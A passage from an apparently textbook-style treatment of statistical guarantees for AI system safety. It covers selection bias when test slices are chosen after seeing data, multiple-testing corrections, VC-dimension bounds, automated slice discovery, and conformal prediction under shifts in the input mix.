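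All these guarantees cover only the groups on the list, so fairness gerrymandering can still occur. Suppose the groups are men, women, black people and white people, and a model's scores are too high for black men and white women but low for everyone else. An adjustment for race plus an adjustment for gender can't single out those two intersections. The regression could produce one threshold for everyone, with a miss rate of 20% in the two intersections and zero in the others, and still meet the 10% limit in all four groups. To protect black men and white women, the developer has to add each intersection to the list and collect enough calibration data from it.

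## Slices chosen after looking at the data

Every certificate so far depends on the developer listing the slices before testing. Suppose instead that a developer tests 1,000 candidate slices on 300 inputs each, and that every slice has a true risk of 2%. Each slice has a 0.23% chance of having no failures in testing, so about two will have none. If the developer publishes only those two, each with the usual upper bound of 0.99%, both certificates are false. The formula for a single slice is still correct, but the developer picked these slices because they happened to have no failures in testing. Statisticians call this *selection bias*.

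If developers can draw slice boundaries freely after seeing the test results, they can make even a very unreliable system look safe. Suppose a system fails on half of all inputs, so that 600 tests give about 300 successes. The developer can draw a boundary that contains all the successes and none of the failures. The resulting slice shows no failures in about 300 tests, but the system may still fail on half of the new inputs that fall inside it.

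### Which choices endanger a safety claim

Searching for bad slices to repair them does not by itself invalidate a certificate. A false alarm wastes some engineering time, and certificates for slices fixed in advance remain valid as long as the system stays the same. The safety claim can become unreliable if the developer then tests the repaired system on the same inputs or treats a search that found nothing as proof of safety.

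Reporting the slices that look good endangers the claim, as the two false certificates show, and so does redrawing a boundary after a failure. Suppose a slice has a risk just over 1% throughout, and the developer tests 600 inputs from it. The whole slice passes at a 1% limit if there is at most one failure, which happens 1.7% of the time. If the developer may also cut the slice in half along any of ten unrelated yes-or-no attributes and certify a half with no failures, the chance of a false certificate rises to about 39%.

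Changing the risk limit after seeing the data, unlike changing the slices, doesn't invalidate the bounds. If a slice fixed in advance has one failure in 300 inputs, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.6%, whatever the limit was. A developer who then raises the limit from 1% to 1.6% has made no statistical error, but has decided after the fact that 1.6% is safe. It would be more honest to publish the bound and say that the slice missed its 1% limit.

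### How often selected bounds fail

The 1,000 identical slices are an extreme case. León and Anderson (2026), in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes*, measured the error in simulated clinical trials, where researchers often single out the group of patients that a treatment seems to harm most. In one set of simulations with 400 patients per trial, the analysis tried about 151 cutoffs on a single patient characteristic and picked the group with the worst apparent effect. It then computed a 95% bound on the harm as if that group had been chosen in advance. The bound held in only 86.6% to 91.8% of trials, depending on the size of the true effect.

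The error was this mild because neighbouring groups differed by only one patient. León and Anderson estimate that choosing among the 151 candidates was like choosing among about two independent ones. Their main simulations, based on a breast cancer trial, used much more varied candidate groups, and the uncorrected bounds held in only 14% to 89% of simulated trials.

The correction repeats the selection on randomly reweighted copies of the data, estimates how much selection exaggerates the effect, and adjusts the bound. Corrected bounds held in 93% to 95% of trials in the first set and 83% to 97% in the second. The lowest figures came from a search that also used patients' outcomes to propose the candidates, a step the correction doesn't cover. In the real breast cancer trial, the selected group of 75 patients appeared to have 2.2 times the rate of recurrence or death under treatment. After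 correction the figure was 1.3, and a benefit could not be ruled out.

The groups selected here looked unusually bad, whereas a developer seeking certificates selects slices that look unusually good, but the bias works the same way. The correction is of little use for slices with no observed failures because, like the bootstrap for overlapping groups, it estimates random variation from the data, and test results without failures show no variation.

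### Fresh data for the chosen slices

The simplest remedy is to choose slices on one set of inputs and certify them on another. The new inputs must come from the same slices, and the developer must not change the system or the slice boundaries between the two steps. The way the developer found the slices then doesn't affect whether the guarantees are valid.

In the opening example, the developer would retest the two perfect-looking slices on new inputs. Certifying both at 1% takes 368 failure-free inputs per slice, because the two tests share the 5% error allowance. If the developer corrected for all 1,000 candidates instead, each slice would need 986 failure-free inputs. Wilson (2026), in *Interpretable and Validatable Uplift Modeling*, stresses that even when fresh data make each chosen group a legitimate target, several claims need a correction for the number of claims to be jointly valid.

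Wilson arranges the chosen groups in a tree and passes a 5% error allowance down it. In one version, the test at the top uses half of the allowance. If it passes, the full 5% goes to the groups below, and if it fails, only the remaining 2.5% does. The probability of making any false claim stays at or below 5%.

When new inputs are hard to get, the developer can split the existing ones. Gui, Small and Ren (2026), in *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies*, point out the price, which is that halving the sample costs power. With 150 clean inputs in the second half, the upper bound for a single chosen slice is 1.98%. Correcting over all 1,000 candidates with the full 300 inputs gives 3.25%, so splitting is better here. If the developer certifies m slices and all the results are clean, an even split gives the lower bound whenever the number of candidates is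 above

m²/δ,

which is 20 for one slice and 980 for seven.

The developer also chooses less well with half the data. Of the 1,000 slices with a 2% risk, about 48 would show no failures on 150 inputs, compared with two on 300. Most of those 48 would then fail the second test.

### Correcting for every candidate

The alternative is to use all the data for both steps and divide δ by the number of candidates. What counts is how many slices the developer *could* have chosen, including those that nobody looked at closely. For the 1,000 slices, the bound becomes

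1 − (0.05/1000)^(1/300) = 3.25%.

This is valid for whichever slices the developer picks, but requires a finite list of candidates that doesn't depend on the test results.

The list of candidate slices can be very long. Suppose the developer can define a slice by any description of up to 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and a fixed classifier decides which inputs match it. There are about 10^80 such descriptions. Because the number of candidates appears inside a logarithm, a chosen slice needs only 18,627 failure-free inputs for a certificate at 1%, about 62 times as many as a slice fixed in advance.

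Auditors skipped this correction in several published privacy audits. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about whether a particular record was in its training data. Auditors attack the model by scoring each record and guessing that it was in the data if the score is above a threshold. They then use the attack's success to calculate a lower bound on the leakage. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that auditors had tried many thresholds and reported the highest bound without correcting for that choice.

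In their simulations, this practice gave a false bound up to 19.4% of the time, when the permitted rate was 5%. In the setting with the highest error, the rate rose from 1.8% with 100 samples per hypothesis to 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000. Dividing the error allowance across a grid of thresholds fixed in advance brought the rate to almost zero.

Dorseuil and colleagues then used valid methods to recalculate the bounds from five published sets of audits. The bounds fell by 5% to 93%, partly because the valid methods are overcautious. Dorseuil and colleagues also advise auditors to choose the correction before seeing the scores, since reporting the best of several valid bounds is another way of selecting results after looking at the data.

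### Infinite families of slices

Some infinite families of slices can be covered with a small margin. Suppose the developer ranks inputs by a difficulty score fixed in advance, and wants to choose after the test where to cut off the easy ones. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which Dorseuil and colleagues use for thresholds, covers every possible cutoff with the same margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single one. For 6,000 random inputs at δ = 5%, that margin is 1.6 percentage points. Wherever the developer puts the cutoff, the share of all traffic that falls below it and leads to a failure is at most the observed share plus 1.6 points. If the slice holds half the traffic, the margin on the failure rate within the slice is twice as large, at 3.2 points.

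*Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning* (Li and Imai, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for clinical trials. Researchers rank patients by predicted benefit from treatment, then compute a lower bound on the average benefit for each top share of the ranking. The bounds hold for every share at once, so researchers can choose the cutoff after looking at the data. The guarantee is for large samples and does not cover changes to the ranking.

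For more complicated boundaries, the standard tool is the *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension*. Two slices that contain the same test inputs have the same test results, so even an infinite family of slices can produce only finitely many different results on one test set.

The family of slices of the form "prompts shorter than t words" can pick out only n + 1 different sets from n prompts of different lengths, because a slice that includes one prompt also includes every shorter one. A family *shatters* a group of inputs if it can pick out every subset of them. Length cutoffs can shatter one prompt, by including it or leaving it out, but not two, because no cutoff includes the longer prompt without the shorter one.

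The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the family can shatter, so it is 1 for length cutoffs. It is 2 for slices with a minimum and a maximum length, and 4 for rectangles, which set a minimum and a maximum on each of two numerical features. Freely drawn boundaries can shatter groups of any size, so their dimension is infinite.

A family with dimension d can pick out at most (en/d)^d different subsets of n inputs, where e is about 2.718 and n is at least d. This is far fewer than all 2^n subsets, and few enough for a union bound. However, the bound can't be applied directly because the possible subsets depend on the test data. The proof uses a hypothetical second sample of n inputs to solve this problem.

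1. Suppose some slice has no failures in the test, although more than a share ε of all traffic both falls in that slice and leads to a failure. The second sample would then contain at least εn/2 of these failures with a probability of at least one half.
2. Mix the two samples and divide them again at random. The chance that all k of these failures land in the second sample is at most 1 in 2^k.
3. Add up this probability over the subsets that the family can pick out from the 2n inputs.

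The probability that any such slice exists is therefore at most

2 × (2en/d)^d × 2^(−εn/2).

With rectangles and 6,000 random inputs, setting this to 5% gives ε = 1.9%. A rectangle with 5% of the traffic and no observed failures could then still have a risk as high as 38%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 321,000 inputs in all, compared with about 6,000 for a rectangle fixed in advance. Sharper versions of the inequality exist, but small slices still need many inputs.

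The VC bound is unnecessary if none of the 6,000 random inputs causes a failure, because the pooled bound on the average risk then covers every large slice, even one chosen after the test. The VC bound is useful when there are some failures in the test but none in the chosen slice.

### Allowing for the selection rule

With *selective inference*, testers keep the chosen slice and its data but calculate how likely the result was given that the slice was selected, rather than how likely it was overall. To do this, they need to know the exact selection rule.

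If the rule is to report only slices without observed failures, every reported slice has none, whatever its risk. The clean records of the two slices in the opening example are therefore no evidence of low risk, and the upper bound on each slice's risk is 100%.

A looser selection rule leaves some information in the failure count. Suppose the developer reports every slice with at most three failures in 300 inputs, and one of them has none. The upper bound on that slice's risk is the risk at which zero failures would have a 5% probability, given that the slice had at most three. This bound is 1.22%, slightly above the usual 0.99%. But a slice with exactly three failures gets no useful bound, because every slice that qualifies has three or fewer, whatever its risk. The developer must also report every slice that qualifies, since picking the best of them would be a second selection.

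Another approach hides part of the data during the search. Gui and colleagues look for groups of people whose income rises if they go to college, by comparing matched pairs in which one person went. The search can use the size of each pair's income difference, but the method hides some of the information about who earned more until the test. It controls the false discovery rate for the groups the search finds. A pass-or-fail result has no size that testers could reveal separately, so for safety certificates this approach is mostly the same as splitting the sample.

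### Using one test set repeatedly

A developer who repeatedly tests and adjusts a slice is choosing among more candidates than they ever test, because each result could have led to a different next step. If the developer sees only "pass" or "fail", ten rounds allow at most 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 different tests. Certifying a slice at 1% after correcting for all of them requires 988 failure-free inputs. If the developer commits to stopping at the first pass, every further test follows a failure, so only ten tests are possible and 528 failure-free inputs are enough.

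Both numbers assume that the developer learns nothing else about the test set. A developer who can read the failed prompts can draw slice boundaries around them, and the number of rounds doesn't limit how many such boundaries are possible. A test set meant for repeated use should therefore stay hidden from the developer, who should replace it after a fixed number of uses.

Madras and colleagues apply a similar restriction in DISCO, their method for finding patterns in a model's behaviour. In its stricter version, the AI agent that proposes the next pattern sees only the range in which the evidence for each earlier pattern falls, not the model's answers. This restriction lets the final correction depend on the number of patterns actually tested instead of the largest number the budget allows. At a false discovery rate of 10%, DISCO found more true patterns than comparable methods with the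 same guarantee. It still uses new queries for each test, and Madras and colleagues leave the reuse of data as an open question.

### Automated searches for bad slices

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, an early tool for such searches. Slice Finder starts with broad slices, such as all men in a census dataset, and adds conditions to narrow them. It flags a slice if the model's errors are worse there than on the rest of the data, by a margin that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

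Because the tool may test thousands of slices, it uses a rule called *alpha-investing*. The search starts with a total error allowance. Each test uses up some of the allowance and each flagged slice restores some, so the number of tests does not have to be fixed in advance. The rule limits the marginal false discovery rate, which is roughly the expected number of false flags divided by the expected number of flags. Its proof requires each test's error rate to hold regardless of what earlier tests found, which is doubtful when overlapping slices share data.

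Later tools differ in the strength of their guarantees. *AutoSlicer* (2022) keeps slices whose p-value is below a threshold and skips those under a minimum size. *GH-ESD* (2025), which searches for errors in vision models, keeps a proposed pattern if its correlation with the errors is at least 0.5 and the p-value is below 0.05. Of 100 proposed patterns with no real relation to the errors, about five would meet the p-value condition by chance, though in a large sample the correlation requirement should remove most of those.

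*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a tool that searches for unintended changes in behaviour after developers modify a model, and it controls the false discovery rate. Because the tool examines typical answers, it may miss rare failures or failures that only an attacker would provoke.

Repantis and colleagues' procedure, JANUS, compares each proposed property of the inputs with decoys, which are copies of the properties with their yes-or-no labels shuffled. A property that beats the decoys must then show a similar difference on separate data. They state that JANUS doesn't guarantee any limit on the false discovery rate. When they shuffled the errors to remove all real patterns, JANUS still reported at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with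 the same second check.

Where these guarantees exist, they cover false alarms but not missed slices. In simulations with 115 to 160 examples, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 percentage points in fewer than 10% of trials. It confirmed the difference in 80% of trials only when the difference was at least 36 points. A slice with a 3% risk has three times the risk that a 1% limit allows, but it differs from a perfect system by only three points, so a search of this size would almost certainly miss it.

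## When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose the developer in the running example launches the system in a new country, and one of the 20 slices, a language, goes from 5% of the traffic to 50%. People ask the same kinds of things in each language as before, and the system answers them in the same way, so only the shares q_k have changed. Each slice certificate stays true because it concerns a single slice, but statements about the average can become false because they depend on the shares.

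### Every mix at once

Whatever the new shares are, none is negative and they add up to 1, so

q_1 r_1 + … + q_K r_K ≤ (q_1 + … + q_K) × max r_k = max r_k.

The average risk under any mix is therefore at most the risk of the worst slice. The intersection-union argument already gives the developer a 95% confidence bound of 0.99% on that risk, so the same number bounds the average under every mix. The 95% confidence applies to all mixes at once, because the bound holds for every mix whenever it holds for the worst slice.

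The bound applies even if the new mix depends on the test results. If the bound is true, a hostile user who sends 1,000 requests to the weakest slice should get at most about ten failures on average. This assumes that the user picks the slice and then sends ordinary inputs from it. The bound no longer applies if the user searches for particular prompts that fail, because that changes the mix of inputs within the slice.

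### How the pooled figure breaks

The pooled bound of 0.05% can fail when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose one of 20 slices has a risk of 0.9% and the others have none. A test can record no failures even when such a slice exists. If traffic is spread evenly across the slices, the average risk is 0.045% and the bound holds. If half the traffic goes to the risky slice, the average rises to 0.45%, nine times the bound.

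A developer who knows something about the future mix can get a figure between the tight one, which holds for one mix, and the loose one, which holds for all mixes. If no slice's share grows to more than c times its share in the test, then no term q_k r_k grows by more than a factor of c, and neither does the average. Multiplying the pooled bound by c therefore gives a valid bound for every such mix.

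| Largest share any slice reaches | Growth factor c | Bound on the average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the tested mix) | 1 | 0.05% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.10% |
| 20% | 4 | 0.20% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.50% |
| 100% (any mix) | 20 | 1.00% |

All five rows follow from the one statement about the tested mix, so the developer can choose the row after seeing the traffic. The rule works well here because the test had no failures. If every slice had had one failure, the last row would be 9.7%, while the bound on the worst slice would be only about 1.6%.

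### Reweighting and sets of mixes

Simultaneous bounds are more useful when some slices have much more data than others. The developer can average the bounds with any weights, including those of a mix nobody considered until after the test. Hait gives this ability to reweight later as one reason to use separate slice bounds despite their drawbacks.

The earlier example had 19 slices with 3,000 clean inputs each and a rare slice with 30. With 1% of the traffic in the rare slice, the average risk was at most 0.38%. If that share grows to 10%, the developer can recalculate from the same slice bounds, without running another test, and gets 2.0%. The worst-slice bound is 9.5% for any mix, so reweighting gives a tighter bound until the rare slice has about half the traffic. Reweighting doesn't help in the running example, because all the slices have the same bound.

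To reweight, the operator has to know the new mix, which they can get from a traffic log without any grading. Before launch there may be only forecasts, say one for ordinary weeks, one for holidays and one for after the launch abroad. If the real traffic is a blend of the three, its average risk is the same blend of the three forecast averages, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The operator can therefore cover every blend by checking only the three forecasts, which are the corners of the set of plausible mixes.

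If the slice bounds hold simultaneously, the developer can check the corners without further correction. If they don't, the developer can test the average under each forecast at the full 5% allowance and claim that all blends are safe only if every test passes. This is another intersection-union test. In Hait's MMLU replay, covering every blend added only 80–100 questions, but the three mixes were similar, and Hait describes the example as an illustration of the mechanics rather than evidence about severe shifts.

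How much a wider set of forecasts raises the largest growth factor depends on how the developer samples. Hait proves that sampling each slice in proportion to its largest share in any forecast minimizes this factor, which then equals the sum of those largest shares. For two forecasts, the sum is 1 plus the fraction of traffic that shifts between slices from one forecast to the other.

In the launch example, 45% of the traffic moves, so the factor is 1.45. Out of 6,000 test inputs, the developer would draw about 2,070 from the growing language and 207 from each of the others. If all 6,000 are clean, the average risk is at most 0.07% under the old mix, the new mix and every blend of the two. The even sample of 300 per slice gave a bound of 0.50% for the same mixes. Hait's three MMLU mixes have a factor of 1.43. For the set of all possible mixes, the factor is 20, which gives the worst-slice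 bound again.

Statistics can't supply the forecasts, as Hait acknowledges. If the real mix falls outside the set, the claim about the set doesn't cover it.

### Adjusting a threshold to a known mix

A threshold set by conformal prediction can also exceed its intended miss rate when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose 90% of the calibration inputs are easy and 10% are hard, and the threshold misses the true answer for 5% of the easy inputs and 55% of the hard ones. The overall miss rate is 10%, as intended. If half of the real inputs are hard, the miss rate rises to 30%.

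Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, correct the threshold as follows.

1. Give every calibration input from slice k the weight q_k/n_k, where q_k is the slice's share in use and n_k is its number of calibration inputs.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and add up the weights until they reach 90%.
3. Use the score at that point as the threshold for all new inputs.

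The miss rate under the new mix is then at most

10% + the largest q_k/n_k,

on average over calibration sets. With half the traffic in a slice that has 300 calibration inputs, the extra term is 0.17 percentage points. It comes from swapping the new input with a calibration input from the same slice. The two are interchangeable, and the swap moves a weight of only q_k/n_k, so it can barely shift the threshold.

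Older weighting methods handle more general changes in the inputs, but they require knowing how much more common each kind of input has become. When developers estimate this from separate data, the older guarantee weakens by half the average error in the weights. For 20 equally common slices and 6,000 inputs, that is roughly two percentage points, while the new guarantee weakens by less than 0.02 percentage points.

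Part of the gain comes from computing the weights from the calibration set itself. If that set happens to contain too many inputs from one slice, each of them gets a smaller weight, which offsets the excess. In Bhattacharyya and Barber's simulations, the method tended to miss too many answers when the weights came from separate data, but not when they came from the calibration set.

The method works even when slices are tiny. With 1,000 equally common slices and three calibration inputs in each, the extra term is 0.03 percentage points, even though three inputs are too few to set a useful threshold for any single slice at a 10% limit. The operator also doesn't need to know which slice a new input belongs to. If the new shares are unknown, they can be estimated from a log of 1,000 unlabelled inputs sorted into slices, which adds at most another 0.1 points.

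However, a single slice with too little calibration data can substantially reduce coverage. Bhattacharyya and Barber construct a case with five equally common slices, one of which has only a single calibration input. The target is 80%, but the sets contain the true answer only 70% of the time, and adding data to the other four slices doesn't help. They expect typical losses to depend more on the average slice size. They also give a stricter version that removes the extra term, but it requires knowing each new input's slice.

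Slices with no calibration data are worse. If they receive more than 10% of the traffic and the answers are numbers, any method that guarantees 90% coverage must return prediction sets with infinite average length.

All of this concerns the average under one mix, so the hard inputs in the example could still have a miss rate far above 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in their textbook that a guarantee within every group also covers every mix of the groups but needs a lot of data per group, while a guarantee for one known change can give smaller prediction sets.

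### When the mix and the slice are both unknown

Separate thresholds give a guarantee within every slice, but choosing the right one requires knowing which slice an input belongs to. A hospital may not record a patient's ethnicity, or the law may forbid using it. In *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, Yang and Jin (2026) remove this requirement by computing a prediction set for each slice and returning every answer that appears in at least one set.

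If the input comes from slice 7, the set for slice 7 contains the true answer with 90% probability, and the combined set includes that whole set. The same is true for every other slice, so the 90% guarantee holds for any mix of slices. This is the worst-slice argument applied to an average guarantee. We don't need to correct for the number of slices, because only the set for the input's own slice has to contain the true answer.

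The drawback is larger sets, especially when different slices lead to different answers. Yang and Jin make the sets smaller by training one score for all the slices, a weighted sum of the probabilities that separate models assign to an answer. They choose the weights to keep the combined set small while still covering every slice. Poorly chosen weights make the sets larger but don't affect the guarantee.

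In their main simulation, with three sources and six possible answers, this produced sets 34% smaller than those from combining standard sets. For numerical answers, the intervals were about 22% narrower. They also tried the method on real data, including estimates of wealth in urban and rural areas. When they calibrated on only one kind of area, the intervals contained the true value as little as about 60% of the time. The combined method stayed close to its 90% target in both.

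### Mixtures inside a slice

Everything so far assumes that r_k stays fixed while q_k changes. But r_k can change too, because a slice such as "medical questions" is itself a mixture. Suppose 95% of medical questions are general ones on which the system never fails, and 5% are about drug doses, where it fails 10% of the time. The slice's risk is 0.5%, so a certificate that it is at most 0.99% is true. If dose questions grow to 30% of the slice, its risk rises to 3% and the certificate becomes false. An operator who watches only the shares of the 20 slices could miss the change, because those shares may have stayed the same.

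The single threshold in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials because the mix of inputs changed. The test inputs were still all school science questions, but more of them were hard.

The growth factor also applies within a slice, so if no part of a slice more than doubles its share, the slice's risk at most doubles. A developer who wants to stay under 1% after any such change can certify the slice at 0.5%, which takes 598 clean inputs instead of 299. The developer doesn't need to know what the parts are. In the medical example, though, the share of dose questions grew sixfold, so a margin of two would have been too small.

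Finer slices make it possible to see changes that would be hidden within a larger slice. If dose questions had their own slice, their growth would be an ordinary change in the mix, and the test would probably have caught the 10% failure rate. But the new slice needs its own 299 clean inputs, and testers who draw medical questions at random have to go through about 6,000 to find 299 about doses. Splitting each of the 20 slices into ten parts would raise the total from 5,980 clean inputs to 59,800.

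Aldirawi and Guo prove a limit on setting thresholds for very small slices. Suppose the expected loss must be at most 1%, losses can be as high as 1, and a slice has fewer than 99 calibration inputs, all with zero loss. Any valid deterministic rule that uses only this slice's data must still choose the most cautious threshold. Counting the new input, there are fewer than 100 inputs, and if one of them is bad, it is equally likely to be any of them. The new input is therefore the bad one with a probability above 1%. A method could avoid this limit by using data from other slices, but it would have to assume something about how the slices resemble each other.

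Splitting a slice helps most when its parts differ widely in risk and their shares of traffic are likely to change. If two parts have the same risk, traffic can move between them without changing the slice's risk, so separating them doesn't justify the extra data. A developer who can't certify the parts separately can still count them in the traffic log. If the share of dose questions doubles and no other part's share grows as much, the operator knows to double the bound for medical questions, from 0.99% to 1.98%, before anyone grades a new answer.

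## When inputs or behaviour change inside the slices

A traffic log that counts dose questions will show when their share of the medical slice grows. But the certificate for that slice can also become false while every share in the log stays the same. The certificate applies to the system, input distribution and correct answers used in the test, and any of these can change afterward.

| What changes | Example | Do unlabelled inputs reveal it? | What becomes of the old test results? |
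|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Patients ask longer, more technical questions | Often | Reweighting may correct them |
| The correct answers | A regulator lowers the safe dose of a drug | No | Some of the grades are now wrong |
| The system | A new model version or a new prompt | No | They describe a different system |
| The kind of input | People start to send photographs | Usually | They contain nothing comparable |

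In the first case, which statisticians call *covariate shift*, some inputs become more or less common, but the correct answer to each input and the system's response to it stay the same. Most of the mathematics below assumes covariate shift.

A change to the system can do the most damage because all the slices share that system. If an update raises the risk in each of the 20 slices from 0.5% to 2.5%, all 20 simultaneous bounds of 1.98% become false. The error allowance δ doesn't cover this possibility, just as it doesn't cover a grader's blind spot. Even a small edit can invalidate a bound. In the HG-CRC experiments, switching to step-by-step prompting raised Qwen's error rate to twice its limit.

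### Two ways to buy tolerance

Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the tested slice, p′(x) its probability after the change, and f(x) the probability that the system fails on it. The old risk r is the sum of p(x) × f(x) over all inputs, and the new risk r′ is the sum of p′(x) × f(x). If no input becomes more than Γ times as likely, then p′(x) ≤ Γ × p(x) for every x, and so

r′ ≤ Γ × r.

This is the growth factor from the previous section, applied to single inputs instead of parts of a slice. With Γ = 3, the bound for one slice in the running example rises from 0.99% to about 3%. To keep the bound under 1% after any such shift, a developer has to certify the slice at a third of 1%, which takes 898 clean inputs instead of 299.

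The other approach measures how far apart the two distributions are. Their *total variation distance* ε is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. If the system always responds the same way to the same input, the inputs on which it fails are such a set, so

r′ ≤ r + ε.

The same bound holds for systems that respond at random. With ε = 5%, the bound rises from 0.99% to about 6%. This is nearly tight, since replacing 5% of the inputs with ones that always fail would bring the risk to 5.9%. To meet a 1% limit, the developer would need ε well below 1%. At ε = 0.5%, a certificate at 0.5% is enough, which takes 598 clean inputs, but once ε reaches 1%, no amount of testing can establish the 1% limit.

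A cap of Γ rules out new kinds of input, because any input that had zero probability in the test must still have zero probability. Total variation allows new kinds of input but counts every changed input as a certain failure. The two conditions can also be used together. If a share u of the inputs after the change is of an untested kind, and no tested input becomes more than Γ times as likely, the risk is at most Γ × r + u. With Γ = 3 and u = 0.2%, that is about 3.2%.

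### Where Γ and ε could come from

Sometimes the operator knows Γ because their own decision determines it. If they restrict the medical slice to hospital staff, who sent a third of the tested inputs, and the staff keep asking the same things, each remaining input becomes exactly three times as likely.

Data alone rarely show how much the inputs have changed. Two samples of written prompts have almost no prompts in common, so a developer cannot compare how often each prompt occurs. The developer can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, but this only gives a lower bound on the difference ε between the two distributions. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + ε)/2, so if a classifier is right 60% of the time, ε is at least 20%. A classifier that does no better than guessing does not show that ε is small, since a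 better one might exist. The differences that matter for a 1% limit are also tiny. At ε = 0.5%, even the best classifier is right only 50.25% of the time, and it would take about 160,000 inputs to distinguish this from coin tossing.

ε is easier to measure when the system changes. The developer can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and count how many answers differ. If none differ in 300 inputs from a slice, then at most 0.99% of answers in that slice changed, with 95% confidence. Adding this to the old version's risk bound of 0.99% gives a bound of 1.98% for the new version, with at least 90% confidence. The comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it suits classifiers better than chatbots, which reword nearly everything. For a chatbot, it is simpler to rerun the original tests, which is valid as long as nobody used them to build the new version.

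### Reweighting old tests

If the developer knows how the inputs changed, they can do better than assume the worst. Each input x gets the weight w(x) = p′(x)/p(x), the number of times more common it has become. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) uses these weights to correct the threshold of conformal prediction. As in Bhattacharyya and Barber's correction for a known mix, the developer sorts the calibration scores and adds up their weights until they reach 90% of the total. But here every calibration input has its own weight, and the total includes the new input's weight, so the threshold differs from one new input to the next. If the new input holds more than 10% of the total weight, the calibration weights never reach 90%, and the method returns every possible answer.

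Under covariate shift, each input's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight, which is larger for inputs that have become more common. Counting each input by its weight therefore restores the guarantee, on average over calibration sets.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, which they divided at random 5,000 times. Without a shift, the intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time. When they made certain inputs more common, this fell to 82.2%, and the correct weights brought it back to 90.8%. The results also varied more from one division to the next, because a few heavily weighted inputs now decided the threshold. A common rule of thumb for this loss is the *effective sample size*,

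(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose a slice has 300 test inputs, 30 of them about drug doses, and the share of dose questions grows from 10% to 55%. Reweighting the test inputs to match the new share gives each dose question a weight of 5.5 and each other input a weight of 0.5, which reduces the effective sample size from 300 to about 92.

The same weights can correct a measured risk. The average of weight × loss over the old test inputs is an unbiased estimate of the new risk, because multiplying p(x) by p′(x)/p(x) gives p′(x). An upper bound computed from this average therefore bounds the new risk. But a single failure can now count as 5.5 failures, so Hoeffding's margin for 300 inputs grows from 7.1% to 39%.

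Even if the system fails on none of the 300 inputs, all the remaining risk could lie in the dose questions, so the bound is 5.5 × 0.99% ≈ 5.5%, the same as from knowing only that Γ = 5.5. The rule of thumb, which treats the test as 92 ordinary inputs with no failures, would give 3.2%, which is too optimistic for a certificate. Weighted conformal prediction has a similar weakness at strict limits. With a 1% limit and 300 calibration inputs whose weights average 1, the prediction set for any new input with a weight above about 3 includes every possible answer.

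### When the developer has to estimate the weights

In practice the developer has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier assigns an input a probability η of being new, the input's estimated weight is η/(1 − η), adjusted for the numbers of old and new inputs. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, warn that this can produce extreme weights where old inputs are scarce. They instead choose capped weights that make the weighted old inputs resemble the new ones on average across many features.

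Their theorem limits the error in coverage to the sum of two terms, one for the remaining mismatch between old and new inputs and one for sampling error. At 95% confidence, the sampling term is about 6.2/√(effective sample size). It is 65 percentage points for an effective sample of 92, and reducing it to one point would take an effective sample of about 387,000. The theorem is therefore useful as a guide to what makes weights good, but not for certifying a 1% limit. On tests that predict the properties of molecules, the method roughly halved the gap between intended and actual coverage compared with earlier approaches. A second version rejects inputs that resemble nothing in the calibration set.

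The errors may also tend to be in the unsafe direction. For one strong shift, *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) predicts that unusually large errors mostly occur when the prediction sets miss too many answers.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) works out what is lost by properly accounting for error in estimated weights. It studies systems that may decline to answer. The goal is to certify that at most a share α of the answers are wrong and that the system answers at least a share β of the new inputs. Without the second condition, a system could pass by answering almost nothing.

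1. Divide the input space into cells in advance, and assume that the shift changes only the cells' shares.
2. Use part of the data to estimate each cell's weight, its new share divided by its old share.
3. For each confidence threshold on a fixed list, take the remaining labelled inputs that the system would answer, and bound the weighted average of (loss − α) from above. The bound must be below zero by a margin that covers the errors in the weights.
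4. Use fresh unlabelled inputs to check that the system would answer at least a share β of the new traffic.
5. Choose a threshold that passes both tests, or refuse to issue a certificate.

The assumption in the first step turns covariate shift into a change in the proportions of smaller slices. Liu and colleagues prove that some such assumption is necessary. If the developer knows only that no weight exceeds a cap, then however much data they have, there are cases where a good threshold exists but every valid method refuses at least half the time.

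They tried the method in 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs in each. It issued certificates in 583 settings with known weights but in only 8 with estimated weights. A method that assumed the worst about the weights issued none. None of the certificates was false. When they used the estimated weights without allowing for error in them, the method issued certificates in every setting, and in 662 the rate of false ones was demonstrably too high. In one setting, the method needed 64 times as much data with estimated weights as with known ones, though the two versions also differed in other ways.

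In their test on real data, Liu and colleagues calibrated on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) and moved to NewsQA (questions about news stories). The system had to answer at least 60% of the new questions with at most 10% of its answers wrong. The method refused in all 2,000 runs, 1,000 each for Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They later checked against the correct answers and estimated that Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions within the 10% limit and DeepSeek about 21%, so refusing seems to have been right. The version without a margin reported success in 99.9% of Llama's runs, although 27.8% of Llama's answers were wrong.

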